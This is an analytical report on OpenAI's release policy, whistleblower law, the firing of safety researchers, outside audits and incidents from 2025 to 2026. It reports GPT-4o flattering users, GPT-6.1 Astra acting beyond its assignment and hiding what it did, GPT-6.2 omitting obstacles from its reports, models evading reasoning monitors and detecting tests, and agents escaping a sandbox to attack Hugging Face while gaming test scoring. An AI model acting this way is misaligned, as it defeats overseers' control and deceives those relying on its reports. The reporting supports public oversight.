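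The signers accepted much of this when they agreed to protect trade secrets. Their compromise works for a researcher who wants to reveal that a launch skipped a test, but it works badly when the same fact is both a trade secret and a warning. Today's models usually write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer, and safety staff read it for signs of bad intentions. If a laboratory found a design that made a model more capable but left less of its reasoning readable, competitors would pay to know how the design works, and the public would have good reason to want to know that it exists. In September 2026 The Information reported security concerns about a secret technique behind OpenAI's Astra model, and OpenAI staff were soon arguing over who had leaked the story.

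### What became of the four requests

Of the letter's requests, OpenAI has come closest to meeting the one about non-disparagement. It changed its terms in 2024, but only after the press had published them.

Staff who want to report anonymously have more options than they did. OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024. Since January 2026, California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has required large developers to run an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to anyone who reports through it. The law also protects safety staff who report to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or a manager with authority to act. It does not create the independent expert body that the signers wanted, and employees who use a company's channel still have to trust the company not to identify them.

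SB 53 is narrow in other ways. It covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. Apart from reports that a developer has violated the law's own requirements, it applies only to catastrophic risks, which Sayidali and colleagues summarise as more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. If an engineer had noticed in June 2026 that OpenAI's agents could get out of their test environment, they would have had to believe that the flaw might lead to harm on that scale to be protected for reporting it. The break-in at Hugging Face the following month did far less damage, so a useful warning about the flaw might not have qualified.

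The U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), a bill that three Republican and three Democratic senators introduced in May 2025, would set a lower bar for protection. It would cover people who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, including contractors and former employees. Luskin's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* explains that they would not have to prove that anyone had broken a law, only that they had acted in good faith. The bill's main sponsor, Senator Chuck Grassley, had written to Altman in 2024 about OpenAI's agreements, and 22 groups have since backed the bill, according to his office's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*.

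The Senate sent the bill to committee. In June 2026 Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons offered nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which gave them a better chance of a vote. In August Sayidali and colleagues, who want stronger protections, were urging Congress to improve the text. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* that by early December members of Congress had also put forward three broader bills on frontier AI, all still pending.

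Whether OpenAI has a culture of open criticism depends on what staff want to say. In 2024 no current OpenAI employee signed the "Right to Warn" letter, which asked for permission to speak, by name. Two years later, 394 current employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a petition asking for help in slowing AI development, but it stated an opinion and disclosed nothing confidential. Objecting to a particular product may be riskier. Sayidali and colleagues write that in January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a planned launch. OpenAI said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies.

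The signers have made the least progress on protection for people who publish confidential information as a last resort. California's law does not cover disclosures to the press, and OpenAI has not publicly committed to this protection.

### The dismissals of October 2026

Around 1 October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI had asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the risk of people losing control of AI, to examine the incident independently, and Korbak was METR's technical contact at the company. Wang helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases.

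OpenAI said at the time that Korbak, Wang and Balesni had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures. On 8 October they published a four-page reply to the company's safety oversight bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they said they had followed the working norms of the time and denied leaking the story about Astra. They argued that the leak had damaged their efforts to get companies to agree on limits for models that people cannot monitor.

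Each described a different reason for their dismissal. Korbak said OpenAI told him, verbally and without details, that it objected to how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote, as quoted by Forlini (2026) in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. Balesni was told on his exit call that he had been talking too much to outside safety organisations, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). He took this as an accusation that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. Wang's dismissal concerned her access to an executive's inbox. She said the company had given her access for recruiting, its IT staff had failed to remove it when she asked, and she had accidentally opened a sensitive email and reported it within minutes.

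OpenAI replied on 9 October that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). It called the matter a breach of trust but did not specify what information was involved. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of violations, and did not link them to METR. It told NPR that the mishandling of information went beyond the three researchers' work with an outside evaluation group. This suggests that the work with that group was at least part of the complaint, which fits what Korbak and Balesni say they heard.

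Two weeks later the Wall Street Journal reported a detail that somewhat supports OpenAI's account. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026), the Journal reported that security staff had asked the researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set messages to disappear in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher, on the messaging app Signal. OpenAI regarded Signal as unapproved but said its use was not the only reason for the dismissals. People who leak secrets use disappearing messages, but so do many people who just care about security. If the messages are gone, neither side may ever be able to show what they contained.

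Both accounts could be partly true. Korbak and colleagues wrote that OpenAI was still developing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation while it was under way. They might therefore have broken a rule in good faith, or done something that managers tolerated in August and punished in October. Nobody outside OpenAI can settle this without knowing which rules the company applied and what the three researchers shared. OpenAI may have fair reasons for withholding that, since describing the information could spread it further.

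Whoever is right, remaining employees who cannot tell which conduct led to a dismissal are likely to avoid anything that resembles it, including frank conversations with auditors. The researchers asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety groups. Whistleblower law would not provide that clarity, because it protects people who report a danger to the authorities, and Korbak was dealing with an auditor that OpenAI had brought in.

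### Access for outside assessors

The researchers mainly feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a pretext to retreat from a promise Altman had made on 12 September 2026 to give independent evaluators ongoing access to the company, similar to employees' access. The promise is directly relevant to the problem the signers raised in 2024, because an auditor with that access could tell the public what staff cannot. OpenAI answered that it remained committed to outside evaluators. In an internal memo that OpenAI shared with NPR, a research leader "strongly" agreed with the three researchers' recommendations and wrote that the company does not dismiss people for raising concerns.

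*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had already published conditions for such work, including time to fix problems before assessors publish their findings. Such a delay is normal for security flaws, where early publication would help attackers. For a finding that a model is unsafe to release, the value of the delay depends on whether the company launches the model in the meantime.

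On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot with METR and three other organisations, so the researchers' worst fear, that OpenAI would stop working with METR, did not come true. Their worry about narrower access looks better founded. Safety researchers told NPR that the programme fell far short of what Altman had promised (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Mowshowitz praised the choice of partners but agreed that the pilot did not amount to employee-level access (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026). He also noted that OpenAI presented the pilot as meeting its commitments under a White House accord and left out Altman's pledge.

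Hashim and colleagues reported that the White House has since given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. OpenAI will need to have auditors by then, but how much they learn will still depend on their access and on whether staff feel safe talking to them.

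## What the record of releases shows

Until outside auditors have better access, most public evidence about gradual release comes from what happened to the models. If OpenAI's theory is right, the record should show that the company finds problems early, while they do little damage, that a fix to one model still holds in the next, and that OpenAI holds back a model that fails a test. It should also show legislatures, courts, employers and schools changing how they deal with AI between releases.

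A careful laboratory that never released its models would also cancel a project after a bad test result. A cancellation is therefore evidence that OpenAI keeps its word, but little evidence that releasing models makes AI safer. That depends on whether public use reveals faults that private testing would miss, and whether society adapts because people have used the models.

### The flattering GPT-4o

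On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished updating GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered people. Users posted conversations in which it praised absurd business plans and supported someone who had stopped taking their medication. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

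In a post-mortem on 2 May, OpenAI explained that the update had done well in automated tests and that users in a small trial had liked it. Some expert testers had warned that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. But none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on launches measured flattery, so the company had to weigh good results against a few people's unease. It relied on the results and launched the update, which it later described as the wrong call.

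Part of the cause was a training signal OpenAI had added based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, since people tend to approve of answers that agree with them. Users' approval helped train the fault into the model and then made it look like an improvement in the trial, which is awkward for a company that expects to learn from use. Public complaints led to the correction, but they work only when a fault is easy to see.

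OpenAI caught the problem within days and could fix it by restoring the old version. It is less clear that the update did little harm. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users, and OpenAI admitted that it had paid too little attention to how many of them relied on it for personal advice. Families have since sued the company over suicides that they blame partly on GPT-4o's tendency to agree with users, and OpenAI denies responsibility. Those suits concern the model's behaviour over many months, so withdrawing one bad update would not have addressed the families' complaints.

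OpenAI promised to test for flattery before launches and to treat faults in behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when it could not quantify them. When it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported a score of 0.052 on its flattery test, compared with 0.145 for GPT-4o (lower is better).

OpenAI was also moving some checks from before release to after it. Nine days before the GPT-4o update, Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company would stop assessing before release whether models could persuade or manipulate people. Those assessments covered topics such as propaganda and elections, and would probably have missed flattery. But the GPT-4o episode is a reason to be wary of leaving such checks until after release, because one bad update can reach hundreds of millions of people in a weekend.

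### The cancelled launch of GPT-6.1 Astra

Seventeen months later OpenAI did cancel a launch. It had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 and expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model had used outside services and taken actions beyond its assignment without asking permission, and had tried to hide what it had or had not done. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) summarises the Journal's report. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) says the model did worse than its predecessor on tests for both unauthorised actions and deception.

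OpenAI found these faults before any customer had the model, and gave up a launch that it could have announced at its developer conference that same day. Of all its release decisions, this one is the clearest evidence that OpenAI acts on its tests. But because the public played no part in finding the faults, the case does little to support the argument that models should be released. OpenAI also gave up less than it might seem, because GPT-6 Astra had been out for less than four weeks and the company still had a new flagship to sell.

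| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's decision |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Slows work on GPT-6 Astra over its hacking ability |
| 3 September | Releases GPT-6 Astra |
| Week of 21 September | Releases the cheaper GPT-6 Sol and Luna |
| By 29 September | Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra |
| 7 October | Updates Sol and Luna |
| 26 October | Releases GPT-6.1 Terra |
| 29 October | Updates Luna again |
| 17 November | Releases GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol |

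GPT-6.2 Astra came out seven weeks after the cancellation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reviewed its system card, the safety report that OpenAI publishes with a major model. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, especially those involving longer work with tools. But they were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work.

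OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 partly because its reports were less truthful than GPT-6 Astra's, then released GPT-6.2, which also did worse than GPT-6 Astra on a test of honest reporting. The faults may differ a good deal in severity, since lying about an action is worse than failing to mention an obstacle. Gangwar's account of the cancellation gives no scores or pass mark, so readers cannot tell from it whether GPT-6.2 met a standard that GPT-6.1 had missed.

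OpenAI added what it called its strongest safeguards yet, and it made the new models refuse more high-risk requests after finding that users could more easily trick them into breaking their rules. But one problem has grown worse over two releases in a row. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reported that the model's written reasoning was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6.2 Astra was even better at evading this monitoring in some tests, and it showed more signs of detecting when it was being tested. OpenAI had found the problem early and disclosed it, but had not fixed it by the next release.

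Mowshowitz argued that similar alignment scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because the tests become more misleading as models improve. If models recognise tests more often, he is right that the same score is weaker evidence of how they behave when they aren't being tested.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The most serious failure on record came from models that the public was not using. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models' hacking ability in an environment that was supposed to be sealed. The models got out and broke into Hugging Face.

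Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a joint report by METR and the safety group Redwood Research. Greenblatt (2026) wrote in a summary of the findings that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, the agents sent some 70,000 messages, and about 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. They already had a way to fake the test's answers and were mostly trying to learn how the scoring worked, so that the fakes would pass.

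Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down on its own, KQED reported. It announced the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asked whether OpenAI's data was safe. OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its own agents were responsible, and said so publicly on 21 July.

Gradual public release could not have revealed this danger beforehand or contained it. The model that led the attack was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. The US government had cleared GPT-5.6 under a voluntary testing scheme on 26 June. Callahan noted on the news site Forkast that its general release came on 9 July, in the middle of the incident. The public version had safeguards that OpenAI had left off during the internal tests.

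OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that models could be more than 100 times less likely to attack the systems around them when run with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. OpenAI believes its public safeguards would have prevented the break-in. If so, it had already built the necessary protection for its customers but had not used it in its own laboratory. This partly supports the theory of gradual release, because the safeguards came out of earlier releases, but it is also a serious criticism of how OpenAI applied the theory.

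In late May, an OpenAI team noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet. The leaders who handled a related outage in early July did not know how significant this was, so OpenAI did not benefit from having found the problem early.

OpenAI locked away the research model and tightened the isolation of its test systems. It now monitors the reasoning of its stronger models whenever they use tools in training or testing. Staff who receive one of the most severe alerts must pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is false. Robinson described a later training run that took two and a half hours to stop. If the rule was already in force then, OpenAI broke it. On 28 August, two days after publishing its account of the incident, the company restarted the large training run it had been holding back, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

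OpenAI also turned the incident into a test, in which models face nearly impossible hacking tasks with a tempting way to cheat available. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its public safeguards, tried to cheat in 56 per cent of trials, and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) indicates that the company used the test again for GPT-6.1 Terra. This is the best evidence that a lesson has carried over from one model to the next, though Apollo Research found that GPT-6 Astra usually detects when it is being tested, which makes its perfect score less reassuring.

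California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta alleges the company misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards. He wants a judge to treat OpenAI as a public nuisance, order it to change its practices and make it give up any profits from those practices. OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out for a challenge that every major laboratory has identified. This reply has some merit, since Anthropic and Meta had reported similar escapes during internal testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

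The suit also challenges a premise of OpenAI's theory, the company's 2023 argument that nobody can plan well for AI's failures without real-world experience. Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). If he can prove that, OpenAI could have learned this lesson without the attack. The warnings from May help his case, though spotting odd behaviour is easier than predicting an attack on another company.

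### Whether society is keeping up

OpenAI also claims that gradual release gives society time to adapt. ChatGPT grew from about 100 million weekly users in November 2023 to more than 800 million in October 2025, which gave many people a chance to get to know the technology, but people can use a product without adapting to its risks. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, so many users missed the old model that the company restored it for paying customers within days.

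New laws are better evidence for OpenAI's case. After ChatGPT appeared, European legislators expanded their draft AI Act to cover models like the one behind it, and California passed its frontier AI law, SB 53, in 2025. Both laws would very likely have been different if chatbots had not been released to the public. But the European rules for such models only began to apply in August 2025, 32 months after ChatGPT's launch, and OpenAI released GPT-5 five days later.

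Lawsuits can be signs both that AI has caused harm and that institutions are adapting to it. Florida's attorney general claims that OpenAI knowingly released ChatGPT while concealing serious risks, as Fischer reported in *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman*. After the Hugging Face incident, a coalition of 15 states demanded answers from the company, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Courts and attorneys general are learning to deal with AI, but they mostly act after harm has been done.

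Between 3 September and 17 November 2026, OpenAI released or updated its main language models six times, an average of 15 days apart. Several were modest updates, so the count overstates how much people had to absorb. Hacking ability is a better measure of pace. OpenAI released its first model with "High" hacking ability in February 2026 and its first with "Critical" ability in September. Critical is the top level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and means that a model can find unknown flaws in well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step.

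Congress has moved much more slowly. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which senators introduced in May 2025, was pending throughout those seven months. In July 2026 members introduced an "AI Kill Switch Act", which would require companies to keep the ability to shut their models down, according to an article republished by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. The White House has been quicker, and in August it briefed companies on a framework for reviewing models before release. However, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework did not define which models or national risks would count.

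The stages within a release have also become shorter. OpenAI took nine months to release GPT-2 in full. GPT-6 Astra went to selected organisations first and was due to reach paying customers "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). A few days is long enough to catch a crude fault but not long enough for institutions to adapt. However, OpenAI reserved the model's most advanced hacking abilities for a handful of partners, according to Fortune (2026). This gives defenders some time to repair their systems.

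The economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to employment records and found in 2025 that chatbots had made no significant difference to earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT's launch, which fits a manageable transition. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used American payroll data and found a 13 per cent relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI. Their result suggests that young workers may bear much of the harm from the transition. Neither study tested whether a different release schedule would have changed the outcome.

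There is even less evidence on how releases affect competition. Google's managers declared a "code red" within weeks of ChatGPT's launch, according to the New York Times, and announced a rival chatbot in February 2023. Three years later Anthropic withdrew a commitment to pause training if its models outgrew its ability to control them. It argued that the world could be less safe if one developer paused while others carried on, Axios reported. Companies react to one another, but no study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have isolated how much OpenAI's releases sped up its rivals.

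### The missing comparison

To find out whether gradual release made AI safer, researchers would need to compare this world with a similar one in which OpenAI had waited. The closest thing to an experiment was in spring 2023, when ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy for about four weeks after the country's privacy regulator intervened. But losing one chatbot for a month does not show what would happen if releases were delayed for years.

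It is unclear whether delaying releases would have raised or lowered the risk of the Hugging Face incident. If OpenAI had kept its models private for longer, it might have run stronger ones internally, with fewer of the safeguards it built for customers. It would also have earned less money and bought fewer chips, so those stronger models might have arrived years later. The effect of delay is also unclear in the GPT-4o episode. Public use exposed the model's flattery, but expert testers had already noticed something wrong, and OpenAI might have listened to them if it had not been planning a launch.

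OpenAI also controls much of the evidence. It limited the METR and Redwood investigation to 7–13 July, although the agents' unauthorised activity had begun in May. The investigators wrote that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it, which is reassuring, but only about that week. Forlini noted that OpenAI's own report omitted the instructions it had given the agents. The company later dismissed two staff who had helped to investigate, for disputed reasons. According to The Decoder, METR has since said that investigators would need to run the models themselves, interview staff and read complete transcripts to conduct a thorough inquiry.

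The record includes only the failures that somebody noticed. Users could see GPT-4o's flattery, and Hugging Face caught the intruders in its own systems. When a model cheats inside OpenAI, there is no outside victim to report it, and OpenAI took a week to discover that its agents had broken into another company.
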